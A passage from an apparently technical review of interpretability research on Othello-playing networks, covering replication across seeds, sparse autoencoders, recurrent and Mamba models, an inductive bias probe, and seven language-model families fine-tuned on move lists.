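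Procrustes alignment can estimate this rotation from the two networks' activations on the same inputs. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model, trained from different seeds. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a set of learned directions, on one copy. In most layers, it reconstructed the other copies' activations less accurately than guessing the average activation would. With the estimated rotation applied, it recovered 85% to 99% of the variance. The rotations were about as large as random ones, with an average distance from no rotation of 31.99, compared with 32.00 expected for random rotations.

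These figures are strong evidence against comparing raw coordinates, but weaker evidence that the copies learned the same features. In a smaller network that McCann trained on nested brackets, the autoencoder recovered 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A high score may therefore show little more than a matching overall spread. A finer measure tests whether each feature is active on the same inputs in two copies of Pythia. On this measure, the average correlations were less than 0.08 before rotation and only 0.25 to 0.44 after it.

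Othello allows a more direct test. Researchers could train a board probe on one network, rotate a second network's activations into the first one's coordinates, and count the squares the probe gets right on new games.

The directions a probe finds can depend on the probe as well as the network. Cao and colleagues fitted a probe like Lee and colleagues', which combines square vectors with label vectors. Across probe seeds, the angle between label vectors changed from 131.3° to 104.5° while accuracy stayed the same. The rule that combines the vectors can undo any stretching of the label vectors, so this angle is not a property of the network.

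### Who trained a new network

Many papers on Othello-GPT study the same set of weights, which Li and colleagues released. Nanda and colleagues and Garg both used this network, and Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 autoencoders on it in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. The recent study of rule violations by Cao and colleagues loads a converted copy of the same weights.

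Other studies did train new networks. The blog post *othello gpt 0* (2025) describes the 6-by-6 replication. Two projects varied the task, *mOthello* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2024) by using several artificial vocabularies for the moves and *MetaOthello* (2026) by using several sets of rules. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) retrained the original design to study it with autoencoders.

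| Study | Network | Seeds for the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | new | one network for each set of games |
| Nanda and colleagues | released weights | none of their own |
| Garg | released weights | none of his own |
| Karvonen and colleagues | released weights | none of their own |
| Cao and colleagues | released weights | none of their own |
| Hazineh and colleagues | new | one network for each size |
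| Baldwin | new | one network for each set of games |
| *othello gpt 0* | new | one |
| Rofin and colleagues | new | one |
| Hua and colleagues | new | results averaged over three seeds |
| Du and colleagues | new | apparently two |
| *MetaOthello* | new | one, because of limited computing power |

Some of the seeds in these papers have nothing to do with training a network. Li and colleagues repeated their probe measurements with 100 seeds and found standard deviations below 0.1 percentage points. This shows that their probe results are stable, but not that a second network would give the same results. Cao and colleagues warn that drawing test games with a new seed is not a replication either, because in their setup the games still come from the same small part of the collection.

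Hua and colleagues come closer by using three seeds, but they report averages, which hide any disagreement between seeds. They also use their probes to compare vocabularies within a network, not to compare networks. For now, the best evidence on seeds for the original design is that probes are about as accurate on Hazineh and colleagues' 8-layer network as on the released one. Similar accuracy is only weak evidence that the two networks share the same geometry.

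### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what a researcher has labelled. A sparse autoencoder looks for structure in activations without labels, by learning to rebuild each vector from a few directions out of a large set. In the standard version that Karvonen and colleagues describe, it computes

f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f(x) + b

Each column of W_d is a direction, and the matching entry of f(x) measures how strongly that direction is present. Researchers call the pair a feature. Training minimizes

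‖x − x̂‖ + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. This is meant to make each feature represent a single fact, such as "there is an opposing disc on D4".

Othello is a good test of this hope because the true board is known. Karvonen and colleagues look for features that almost always indicate a particular disc on a particular square, then rebuild the board from them. The result depends heavily on the kind of autoencoder. Cao and colleagues compared eight kinds on the same layer of the released network, choosing versions that used similar numbers of features at a time. The autoencoders' scores for rebuilding the board ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, where 1 is perfect. A poor score can therefore come from the autoencoder, even when a linear probe can recover the board almost perfectly from the same activations.

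Du and colleagues trained autoencoders on every layer of their own 8-layer network, which learned from the same synthetic games as the original. They used 10 autoencoder seeds per layer. From each seed, they picked up to 50 features that best distinguished a square's possible states, and they counted how often each square appeared among these features. Corners and edges dominated in the first layer, while central squares became more prominent in layers 2 and 4. They suggest this shift may reflect how often discs on the central squares flip.

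Adding up 10 seeds produces a smooth picture even if the seeds disagree. To show that the pattern is robust, they would have to compare the 10 maps with one another instead of relying on the combined result.

They also looked for features that track stable discs, which nobody can flip for the rest of the game. They counted the squares for which a feature predicted stability well, and found most of them in layers 2 to 4. A second seed gave the same broad pattern, but the individual features behaved differently. With the first seed, only one feature still predicted stability in the last two layers, for 6 squares in each. With the second seed, two features did, for about 7 squares each.

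The features may represent which squares are occupied rather than which discs are stable. Du and colleagues' labelling rule counts every corner disc as stable, along with any edge disc next to a stable one, whatever their colours. This is only approximately right, since a player can sometimes flip a white disc next to a black corner. It also makes the labels depend only on which squares are occupied, not on who owns the discs. One of their layer-2 features predicts stability best at a corner and steadily worse along the edge away from it, as a feature for "this corner is occupied" would. Du and colleagues suggest that corner and edge features may explain the result.

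### Separating the autoencoder's seed from the network's

The difference between the results from Du and colleagues' two seeds is hard to interpret because they describe the second seed in one place as a repetition of the analysis and in another as a different Othello model. If they changed both the network and the autoencoder, either change could have caused the difference.

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can learn very different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the autoencoders' initial weights. They matched the features of each pair and counted a feature as shared if its input and output directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. In one layer of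 Pythia-160M, 42% of the features were shared. For larger autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Since both autoencoders in a pair were trained on the same activations, a rotation between networks cannot explain the mismatch.

These percentages don't carry over directly to Othello. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between smaller autoencoders, and between those trained with the penalty in the formula above, which Du and colleagues also give. Researchers comparing features from two Othello networks first need to know how much two autoencoders trained on the same network agree. Otherwise, they can mistake a difference between the autoencoders for a difference in how the networks represent the board.

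A feature's absence from one run also doesn't necessarily mean that information is missing. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Removing unstable features, those that rarely reappeared, had little effect on reconstruction or on GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

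The unstable features of different runs also lay in much the same region of activation space. The autoencoders seem to have described that region using different directions, as two people might describe the same flat surface with different pairs of axes. The overlap is slightly weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the region had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and regions that large overlap considerably by chance. Still, two Othello autoencoders could split the information about neighbouring squares in different ways while capturing the same board. Comparing whole subspaces, or probe directions after alignment, would avoid mistaking such a split for a difference between networks.

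### The same board from different rules

The "bag of heuristics" analysis of Othello-GPT found evidence that the network works out the board by combining many small rules, each of which covers a few squares and is usually but not always right. This suggests that two networks could reach matching board representations using different rules.

One such rule applies when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied. It pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", because a flip would give those squares to the player who just moved. The rule does not depend on whose discs were there, so it sometimes applies when it shouldn't. The network then takes longer to reach the correct board state, and later layers correct the mistake.

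A single procedure for flipping discs would be difficult for a transformer to use. Which discs a move flips depends on the board just before the move. The network finishes computing that board only in its later layers, so the early layers at the next position don't have access to it and have to use partial results.

The analysis found similar rules for choosing moves. A move is legal if it completes at least one of 15 to 18 line patterns, depending on the square, with 1,036 patterns across the whole board. In the fifth to seventh layers, neurons tied to a single move recognized 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off a pattern neuron in the fourth to seventh layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, which suggests that other parts of the network often do the same job. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons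 seem to suppress their moves. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which helps because edge and corner squares rarely become legal early in a game.

The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains one compact algorithm. But if their account is broadly right, the board score for a square is a sum of many contributions, and different sets of rules can produce nearly the same sum. One network might detect most flips of D4 along rows in an early layer and correct the columns later, while another does the reverse. Training optimizes only the resulting predictions, so there is no obvious reason for two seeds to produce the same set of rules.

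McCann's bracket networks gave nearly the same outputs when trained from different seeds, but after alignment, the effect of removing a component from one network only moderately predicted the effect in another, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69. If Othello networks differ in the same way, they should make their rare illegal moves on different boards, because each network's rules would fail in different cases.

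## Recurrent and state-space models trained on Othello

All the networks described so far are transformers, which use attention to combine information from earlier moves, so their board representations might depend on attention. Recurrent networks and state-space models such as Mamba read a game one move at a time and carry forward a state of fixed size. Because they have no attention heads, training them on Othello can show whether a network needs attention to form a board representation.

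Several recurrent and state-space models almost always make legal Othello moves, and what they learn from the moves helps them answer new questions about the discs. But no peer-reviewed study seems to have trained ordinary board probes on such a model, so there are no results yet to compare with the 99% accuracies from transformers.

### How a fixed-size state changes with each move

The simplest recurrent neural network (RNN) updates its state with

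h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b)

where x_t is the vector for the latest move, h_t is the state after it, and W, U and b are learned weights. The function tanh squeezes each number to between −1 and 1. The network predicts the next move from h_t alone. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) adds learned gates that control how much of the state it keeps and how much it overwrites. Both kinds usually have several layers, each reading the output of the one below.

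This update has the same form as the game itself, since the board after a move depends only on the previous board, the player and the move. An RNN could in principle keep the board as its state and edit it by applying the flips once per move. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025), which introduces a recurrent language model, points out that a transformer can't change the keys and values it has stored for earlier tokens, so it has to track the board differently.

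Mamba is a state-space model, a kind of recurrent network with a simpler update that computers can run in parallel during training. For each channel of a layer it computes

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

Here x_t is one number from the layer's input, h_t is the state, a short list of numbers, and y_t is the output. The first term shrinks the old state and the second adds to it. The numbers in A are negative and fixed after training, so each shrinking factor lies between 0 and 1. The layer computes Δ_t, B_t and C_t from its current input, so how much of the old state it keeps and what it adds can vary from move to move. *ChessMamba*, which describes a chess engine built on such layers, explains that this is the "selective" part of the design.

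However, neither how much the state fades nor what is written to it depends on what h_{t−1} already holds. Which discs a move flips depends on the discs already on the board, so a Mamba layer cannot apply the flipping rule to a board stored only in its own state. It needs information about the board from lower layers, much as a transformer does. An RNN or LSTM therefore differs more from a transformer than Mamba does, because it could compute the board by updating a copy stored in its own state.

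A network with a fixed-size state also doesn't have to track the board. Specifying a board takes about 101 bits (64 squares with three possibilities each), while listing 60 moves in order takes at most about 272 bits, and one layer of 768 numbers can hold either. A recurrent network could store the whole move list and work out legal moves from it, so if it learned to represent the board, limited memory wouldn't be the reason.

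### Five architectures trained to play

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison, covering an RNN, an LSTM, a transformer, Mamba and Mamba-2 (a faster variant with a simpler fading factor). All five networks had a width of 768 and were trained to predict Othello moves on a dataset the same size as Li and colleagues' synthetic one. The RNN and LSTM had 6 layers, the transformer had 12, and the two Mamba networks had 24, which is comparable to 12 transformer layers because each Mamba layer does less.

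Vafa and colleagues found that the top prediction was legal 99.2% of the time for the RNN, 99.6% for the LSTM and 99.9% for the other three models. They describe the rate as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another, and their measurements support the second description.

A network can therefore learn to make legal moves without attention. The RNN has a higher error rate than the transformer, but it is also much smaller. Going by the layer counts and widths, the RNN and the transformer have roughly 7 million and 85 million weights in their layers, respectively, so the difference in error rate doesn't show that the RNN's architecture is worse suited to the task.

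Making legal moves is weak evidence of a board representation, as the results from the shallow GPTs showed. Vafa and colleagues looked for stronger evidence by testing how the networks generalize to new tasks.

### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize in one way rather than another when the examples allow several. If a network has organized its knowledge of Othello around the board, then after being trained on a label for one sequence of moves, it should give the same label to other sequences that lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues test this with what they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike the probes discussed so far, which read fixed activations, this one trains the whole network further.

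For Othello, the test runs as follows:

1. Collect sequences of moves and work out the board that each one produces.
2. Give every distinct board a random label, 0 or 1. Two sequences that reach the same board always get the same label.
3. Fine-tune the network (train it further) on 100 labelled sequences.
4. Record its predictions for other sequences.
5. Repeat this with 100 different datasets, starting each time from the same pretrained network, and compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

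Write φ(x) for the board that a sequence x produces and m_D(x) for the prediction of the network fine-tuned on dataset D. The function 1(a, b) equals 1 if a and b are the same and 0 otherwise, and E stands for an average over datasets and pairs. The first score measures whether equal boards get equal predictions:

R-IB = E[1(m_D(X_i), m_D(X_j)) | φ(X_i) = φ(X_j)]

The second measures whether different boards get different ones:

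D-IB = 1 − E[1(m_D(X_i), m_D(X_j)) | φ(X_i) ≠ φ(X_j)]

A network that always predicts 0 does perfectly on the first score and fails the second, so the two have to be read together. They closely resemble the compression and distinction tests that Vafa and others had earlier applied to models without fine-tuning. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They give the opposite scale in one sentence of their appendix, but then describe large values as meaning a stronger bias towards the board, which agrees with the scale in their results.

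Two sequences from random games almost never reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network that only recognized reordered lists of moves would appear to recognize boards. To make this less likely, Vafa and colleagues picked one board that many ten-move openings reach and took 210 openings that lead to it. They used these openings and all their shorter beginnings, 2,100 sequences in total.

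This limits the test to the first ten moves of games that converge on a single board. It also makes most of the different boards easy to tell apart, because about nine in ten pairs of these sequences differ in length. Every move adds a disc, so a network could separate those boards just by counting moves.

Vafa and colleagues ran the same test on networks that had not been trained on Othello moves. These are the results for both kinds:

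| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, trained on moves | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, trained on moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training on moves made predictions for equal boards more alike in the four networks without attention, and predictions for different boards more alike in all five networks. A high D-IB means little on its own. The untrained RNN, for example, separated nearly all the different boards, but it also separated most of the equal ones, as a network would if it treated every sequence as unrelated to the rest.

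Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks do not use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. They also write that all five networks did worse on Othello than on a simpler problem, in which an agent moves left and right along a line of five positions. All five did have a lower D-IB on Othello, but only the LSTM had a lower R-IB.

The transformer's results are the strangest because learning Othello left its R-IB unchanged and lowered its D-IB, where higher is better. Either learning the game gave the transformer no tendency to generalize by board, or the two scores don't measure what it gained.

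### What the networks carry over to new tasks

Vafa and colleagues' other experiments favour the second explanation. They fine-tuned the same networks to answer three questions after every move: whether black or white has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half of the board, and whether black has more discs along the edges. The answers depend on flips, so the list of moves does not give them directly. These are the accuracies for the first and third questions:

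| Network | More discs, untrained | More discs, trained on moves | Edges, untrained | Edges, trained on moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RNN | 75.5% | 79.2% | 81.6% | 96.4% |
| LSTM | 78.6% | 90.1% | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| Transformer | 75.4% | 95.6% | 96.7% | 99.6% |
| Mamba | 81.6% | 93.7% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Mamba-2 | 82.1% | 97.0% | 96.9% | 99.5% |

Training on moves helped every network on every question. The gains were largest for the transformer and the two Mamba networks on the count of discs, and Mamba-2 ended slightly ahead of the transformer. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that networks without attention learn something about who owns the discs. It doesn't show that they have a board representation, because a network could learn part of the answer when fine-tuning changes its weights. However, the untrained networks had the same chance and did worse.

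Vafa and colleagues present these results as support for their scores, arguing that networks with a better inductive bias transfer better. They combine the two scores into the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and report its correlations with accuracy on the three new questions as 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960, without signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes, to within rounding, but the signs are negative, meaning that networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse on these questions.

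The untrained RNN accounts for much of the negative correlation. Its D-IB of 0.990 gives it a ratio of about 23, while no other network exceeds 5, and its accuracy was the lowest or second lowest on each question. The correlations are still negative among the five networks trained on moves, at about −0.6 to −0.7, so the combined score does not predict how well a network will handle new questions about the board.

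The scores also depend heavily on the number of labelled examples used for fine-tuning. With 10 examples instead of 100, the trained transformer had an R-IB of 0.862 and a D-IB of 0.363. With 500, it had an R-IB of 0.578 and a D-IB of 0.853. The other four networks' scores changed in the same directions, and most of these changes are larger than the differences between architectures. The ranking also changes, since the transformer had the highest R-IB with 100 examples and Mamba had the highest with 500. The first table therefore does not reliably rank how well each architecture represents the board.

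### Generalizing by the set of legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suggest that if the networks do not generalize by board, they might generalize by the set of legal next moves, because that is all a network needs for the task it was trained on. Two boards can differ in several discs and still allow exactly the same moves.

They tested this by splitting D-IB in two. One half covers pairs of different boards with the same legal moves, and the other covers pairs whose legal moves also differ. If a network groups boards by their legal moves, it should give more similar predictions within the first kind of pair, which means a lower score. All five networks did:

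| Network | Different boards, same legal moves | Different boards, different legal moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RNN | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Vafa and colleagues report that every gap is statistically significant. Legal moves may not be the only cause, though, because boards with the same legal moves probably also share other features, such as which player is to move. Running the same split on untrained networks would help separate the effect of legal moves from the effect of these other features, but Vafa and colleagues report the split only for trained networks.

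A bigger problem is that the networks' tendency to group boards by legal moves explains little of their low scores. The scores in the right-hand column are almost identical to the overall D-IB scores (0.625 against 0.624 for the transformer). The overall score is an average over both kinds of pair, so pairs with the same legal moves must make up less than 1% of the total. Nearly all of the networks' failures to separate different boards therefore involve boards with different legal moves.

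In a second, more direct test of the idea, Vafa and colleagues took a network that had learned to predict moves and fine-tuned it to output the whole board. Mamba's predicted boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on those boards frequently matched those on the true board. They describe this as recovering "enough of" the board to calculate the next moves.

In this test, a prediction counts as correct only if all 64 squares are right. A model that gets 99% of squares right, with independent errors, would produce a perfect board only about 53% of the time. At 99.6%, the best accuracy Nanda and colleagues found with linear probes, it would do so about 77% of the time. So a network can fail this test quite often and still represent the board as well as Othello-GPT does. The pattern of errors is more informative than their number, and it fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that a GPT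 represents squares less accurately when they don't affect the next move.

### Whether this conflicts with successful board probes

Board probes and the inductive bias probe measure different things, so a network can do well on one and badly on the other. A linear probe uses many games to learn where a network represents each square, while the inductive bias probe tests which similarities between sequences affect a network's predictions when it has only 100 examples.

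A network scores well on R-IB only if it represents the board and its predictions on the new task do not depend on anything else it encodes about the game, such as the order of the moves. Suppose a network represents the board perfectly but also encodes which square was played last. Fine-tuning might link the random labels to the last move, and two sequences with the same board would then get different predictions, even though a board probe on the network would still be perfectly accurate.

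Which layers represent the board also matters. As the edits to single layers suggested, a GPT has probably converted most of its board representation into move scores by the last two layers. If fine-tuning mainly changes how the network uses its last layer, it will draw mostly on information about legal moves. This would produce the kind of grouping Vafa and colleagues found, even if the network represents the board accurately a few layers earlier.

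Vafa and colleagues object that ordinary probes cannot show which of the decoded facts a network uses, and that probe results depend on how the researcher labels the board. The inductive bias probe requires only knowing whether two boards are equal. Interventions answer the first objection for Othello-GPT, but only for next-move prediction, the task it was trained on. They do not show that the network would use its board representation when learning another task.

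Given the problems with the scores, the results are only modest evidence against the claim that learning to predict moves makes the board the network's default way of grouping games. They do not contradict the weaker claim that transformers trained on Othello represent the board and use that representation to choose moves.

Vafa and colleagues also cite *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* to support the view that these networks rely on heuristics instead of the board. That paper makes a narrower claim than the citation suggests. It accepts the evidence from probes and edits that the network computes and uses a board, and describes small rules by which the network does so.

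### Looking for a board inside Mamba

Vafa and colleagues did not report ordinary board probes for any of their five networks. Such probes would be fairly simple to run, though a researcher would have to choose what to probe. Each Mamba layer has an output vector, like a transformer's residual stream, and an internal state h_t, which may code the board differently. Under relative coding, which labels discs as mine or yours, the label of an unflipped disc reverses after each move. Mamba's fading factors are never negative, so fading alone cannot reverse the sign of a stored number. A Mamba network might therefore store discs by colour and convert them to mine and yours only when it reads the state out. Probes could then favour relative coding in the layer outputs but black and white in the internal state.

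One project, the GitHub repository othello_mamba by the user alxndrTL, applies Mamba to Othello. In notes on a related code library, reproduced on the *mamba.py* page of the software index Ecosyste.ms, alxndrTL explains that users can train Mamba or Jamba, a design that mixes Mamba and attention layers, from scratch and easily swap in a transformer for comparison. That set-up would suit this question, but the project is not peer-reviewed, and accounts of it outside the repository give no model sizes, training data, legal-move accuracy or probe results by layer, so it cannot yet count as evidence for or against a board representation.

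The nearest comparison with published details is *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, which is also not peer-reviewed. It describes a Mamba network and a transformer, each with 50 million parameters, trained with the same settings on the same amateur chess games, written out character by character. The final Mamba network had 29 layers, a width of 512 and 32 numbers in the state of each channel. Its author based this shape partly on the Othello Mamba work.

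Mamba won more games than the transformer throughout training and usually lost fewer through repeated illegal moves. The comparison is not perfectly even, because the final Mamba design was chosen after trials of three 50-million-parameter versions and some smaller networks. Against a weak version of the chess engine lc0, the final Mamba network won 74.9% of games and the transformer 71.2%. After 20 random opening moves, which produce positions unlike those in ordinary games, the rates fell to 45.6% and 42.4%. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since random moves can leave a player in a losing position. The two rates fell by similar amounts, which suggests that Mamba plays unfamiliar positions about as well as the transformer does.

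In the trial networks, increasing the state size from 16 to 24 numbers per channel slightly improved the share of legal moves. But a wider and deeper network with 16 numbers per channel won clearly more games than a smaller one with 32. This fits the estimate that memory is not the main constraint in a board game of this length.

The author trained linear probes only on the Mamba network, using 14,000 games for training and 5,000 for testing. Two probes predicted lc0's assessment of the position and how much the latest move had changed it. A third predicted the material balance, the total value of one side's pieces minus the other's, with high accuracy, though the author shows the results only as coloured charts. None of the probes predicted which piece was on a particular square. The material balance result is some evidence that Mamba tracks the pieces, as the author concludes, because chess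 notation marks a capture without naming the captured piece, so getting the balance exactly right requires knowing what stood on the square. But a network could get close by counting each side's captures, and the author did not run the probes on an untrained network as a control.

The accuracy also did not rise steadily with depth, whereas in Othello-GPT it does. It dropped sharply in a few scattered layers and recovered in the next. The author suggests that Mamba can build and use a representation within a single layer. Alternatively, the probes may read what each layer adds, in which case a dip would mean only that the layer adds little information about material. The project's public repository, *chess-mamba-vs-xformer*, includes the trained networks and the probe scripts, so other researchers could train probes for individual squares on both architectures without training a new network.

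A more recent recurrent network, RWKV-7, has also learned Othello, but from text that includes the board. Its developers trained versions with 9 million and 26 million parameters on 6 million samples. Each sample begins with a drawing of the current board, then lists the legal moves with an evaluation of each, and ends with the chosen move and the resulting board. The networks learned the format first, then how to update the board, and their evaluations kept improving throughout training. A network without attention can therefore learn to work out flips when it is trained to write out the resulting board, but the experiment did not test whether it would form a board representation from a list of moves alone.

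## Seven language-model families trained to play Othello

The Othello networks described so far were fairly small, and most started from random weights. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven published families of language models (GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on lists of Othello moves. They trained two versions of each family, one starting from weights already trained on ordinary text (pretrained) and one without that earlier training (non-pretrained).

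After training on the full synthetic dataset, all 14 versions had a legal-move error rate below 0.1%. This is good evidence that the ability to play legally doesn't depend on the details of one transformer design. The paper's other claims, about architecture, size and pretraining, rest on smaller training sets and are much less secure. Yuan and Søgaard presented the work as a poster at an ICLR workshop on world models, although the paper's header labels it a conference paper.

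### The models and the games

GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 are decoder-only models, like Othello-GPT. They use a single stack of layers to predict the next move from the moves so far. BART, T5 and Flan-T5 are encoder-decoder models, a design suited to tasks such as translation. The encoder processes the whole input text, and the decoder then generates the output using the encoder's result and the output so far.

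A list of moves has no natural division into input and output. Yuan and Søgaard give BART's encoder only the first token of the sequence. The decoder processes almost the whole game, so BART works here much like a decoder-only model.

The models also vary widely in size. The smallest published GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters, while Mistral and the smallest LLaMA-2 have about 7 billion. All are larger than Othello-GPT, which has 25.3 million.

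Both datasets came from Li and colleagues. Yuan and Søgaard set aside the last 20,000 games of each, half for validation and half for testing, and trained on subsets of the remaining games, from 2,000 up to all of them. They used the software library's default settings for every model. They mention no repeated runs, so each error rate probably comes from a single training run.

### What "non-pretrained" means with an adapter

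For LLaMA-2 and Mistral, Yuan and Søgaard used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to train a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method for adapting pretrained language models to new tasks. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ frozen and adds a small trainable correction:

h = W₀x + BAx

The matrix A reduces the input x to r numbers, where r is the rank of the adapter, and B expands them back to full size. Training changes only A and B. Since B starts at zero, the model initially behaves exactly as it did before.

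A rank-r adapter for a matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs has r(n_in + n_out) weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) mentions a width of 4,096 and uses a rank of 8. For a square matrix of that width, the adapter has 65,536 weights, about 0.4% of the matrix's 16.8 million.

Hu and colleagues expected a small correction to be enough because a pretrained model has already learned most of what it needs. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so it is unclear how the "non-pretrained" LLaMA-2 and Mistral were trained. Yuan and Søgaard may have frozen the random weights and trained an adapter on top of them, or they may have trained all the weights of the non-pretrained versions and used LoRA only for the pretrained ones. In the second case, the two versions differ in how much of the model could change as well as in their starting weights. No later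 version of the paper, published review or released code appears to settle the question.

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) describes transformers with two hidden layers in which training changed only the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, and the unembeddings, which turn vectors back into predictions, leaving the other weights at their random initial values. These networks reached perfect accuracy on four algorithmic tasks, consistently across ten random initializations. Othello is probably harder, but the result makes it plausible that a large random network with adapters could learn something about the game.

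Zeng and Lee (2023) prove in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* that, under mild conditions, adapters can turn any frozen transformer into any other transformer of the same size if their rank is half the width of the network. At a width of 4,096, that means a rank of 2,048, and an adapter of this rank has 2,048 × 8,192 weights, as many as the square matrix it corrects. So the proof gives little reason to expect a small adapter to succeed. But that rank is sufficient and may not be necessary, and a network that plays Othello could be far simpler than Mistral. The proof also doesn't show that training would find suitable adapters.

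It is unclear whether LLaMA-2 and Mistral were trained in full or with most of their weights frozen at random values. If most weights were frozen, the models must have built any board representation largely from random features, which would be a striking result. Full training would make them two more examples of large transformers that learned Othello. Until this is resolved, the non-pretrained versions of the other five families are better evidence that a newly initialized language model can learn the game.

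### Error rates by number of games

Each cell gives two error rates, in percent, first for the non-pretrained version and then for the pretrained one. All models were trained on synthetic games. The last column is from a second test in which the models generate two moves in a row.

| Family | 2,000 games | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million | Full set | Full set, two moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
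| GPT-2 | 49.2 / 74.4 | 26.8 / 32.4 | 13.6 / 19.9 | 10.4 / 14.1 | <0.1 / <0.1 | 5.2 / 6.2 |
| BART | 73.6 / 77.2 | 31.7 / 35.8 | 14.2 / 24.4 | 16.3 / 16.6 | <0.1 / <0.1 | 4.2 / 5.1 |
| T5 | 65.8 / 69.4 | 28.7 / 36.9 | 15.7 / 32.6 | 10.1 / 13.9 | <0.1 / <0.1 | 3.4 / 4.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 35.6 / 70.3 | 23.7 / 25.4 | 21.2 / 45.0 | 7.7 / 8.7 | <0.1 / <0.1 | 2.8 / 3.9 |
| LLaMA-2 | 57.1 / 74.6 | 35.4 / 41.5 | 16.9 / 33.4 | 10.2 / 7.6 | <0.1 / <0.1 | 5.5 / 5.2 |
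| Mistral | 48.2 / 33.8 | 34.4 / 30.6 | 17.7 / 18.2 | 8.3 / 7.7 | <0.1 / <0.1 | 3.0 / 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 45.9 / 46.5 | 37.8 / 39.3 | 20.1 / 23.4 | 9.2 / 10.8 | <0.1 / <0.1 | 3.3 / 3.9 |

On the full championship dataset, the non-pretrained models had error rates between 3.6% and 5.7%, close to the 5.17% that Li and colleagues found for their network.

Every model had an error rate of at least 7.6% with 2 million games and below 0.1% with the full set of roughly ten times as many, a surprisingly steep drop. Other researchers reached low error rates with less data. Baldwin's network reached 0.2% with 5 million games, and the 6-by-6 network reached 0.03% with 2 million, though on an easier board.

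The length of training may explain the difference. Baldwin trained for 40 passes through his games. If Yuan and Søgaard's models made the same few passes through every dataset, a model with 2,000 games received about one ten-thousandth as many weight updates as a model with the full set. The columns for small datasets would then show how well the models play after very little training rather than the best they could do with that many games.

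### The second move

Yuan and Søgaard added the two-move test to measure planning. They argue that predicting only the next move leaves out the deeper decisions that play requires, and that generating two moves shows how well a model understands strategy.

But the test measures whether moves are legal, and a legal second move requires no strategy. Suppose the model's first move from the starting position is D3. This turns D4 black, so the model has to update the board and find a legal move for white, such as C5. It doesn't have to evaluate whether D3 was a good move, and the synthetic games contain no good or bad play to learn from.

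A language model normally generates two moves by predicting one, adding it to the list and predicting again, so the second step is ordinary next-move prediction in a game one move longer. If a model predicts an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time at each step, less than about 0.2% of its two-move predictions should contain an illegal move. On the full synthetic set, the non-pretrained models had two-move error rates of 2.8% to 5.5%, at least 14 times that rate.

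Something other than the difficulty of Othello is probably responsible. The end of the game could contribute, because a model that predicts the last move of a 60-move game has no legal second move to make. Counting those cases as errors would add about 1.7 percentage points to every model's error rate, so it can't explain why LLaMA-2's is twice as high as Flan-T5's. Forfeited turns may also contribute, since Garg found that even the original network makes more errors just after one. Counting errors by move number would help separate these causes. The two-move results show that the models differ in some way that the one-move test misses, but without that count it's hard to say that the difference is in planning.

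### Architecture and size

Yuan and Søgaard conclude that neither encoder-decoder nor decoder-only models are clearly better, and their figures support this. Among the non-pretrained models, the encoder-decoder families had a lower average error rate with 20,000 games (28.0% against 33.6%), but the decoder-only families did better with 2 million (9.5% against 11.4%). At 200,000 games the averages were almost equal.

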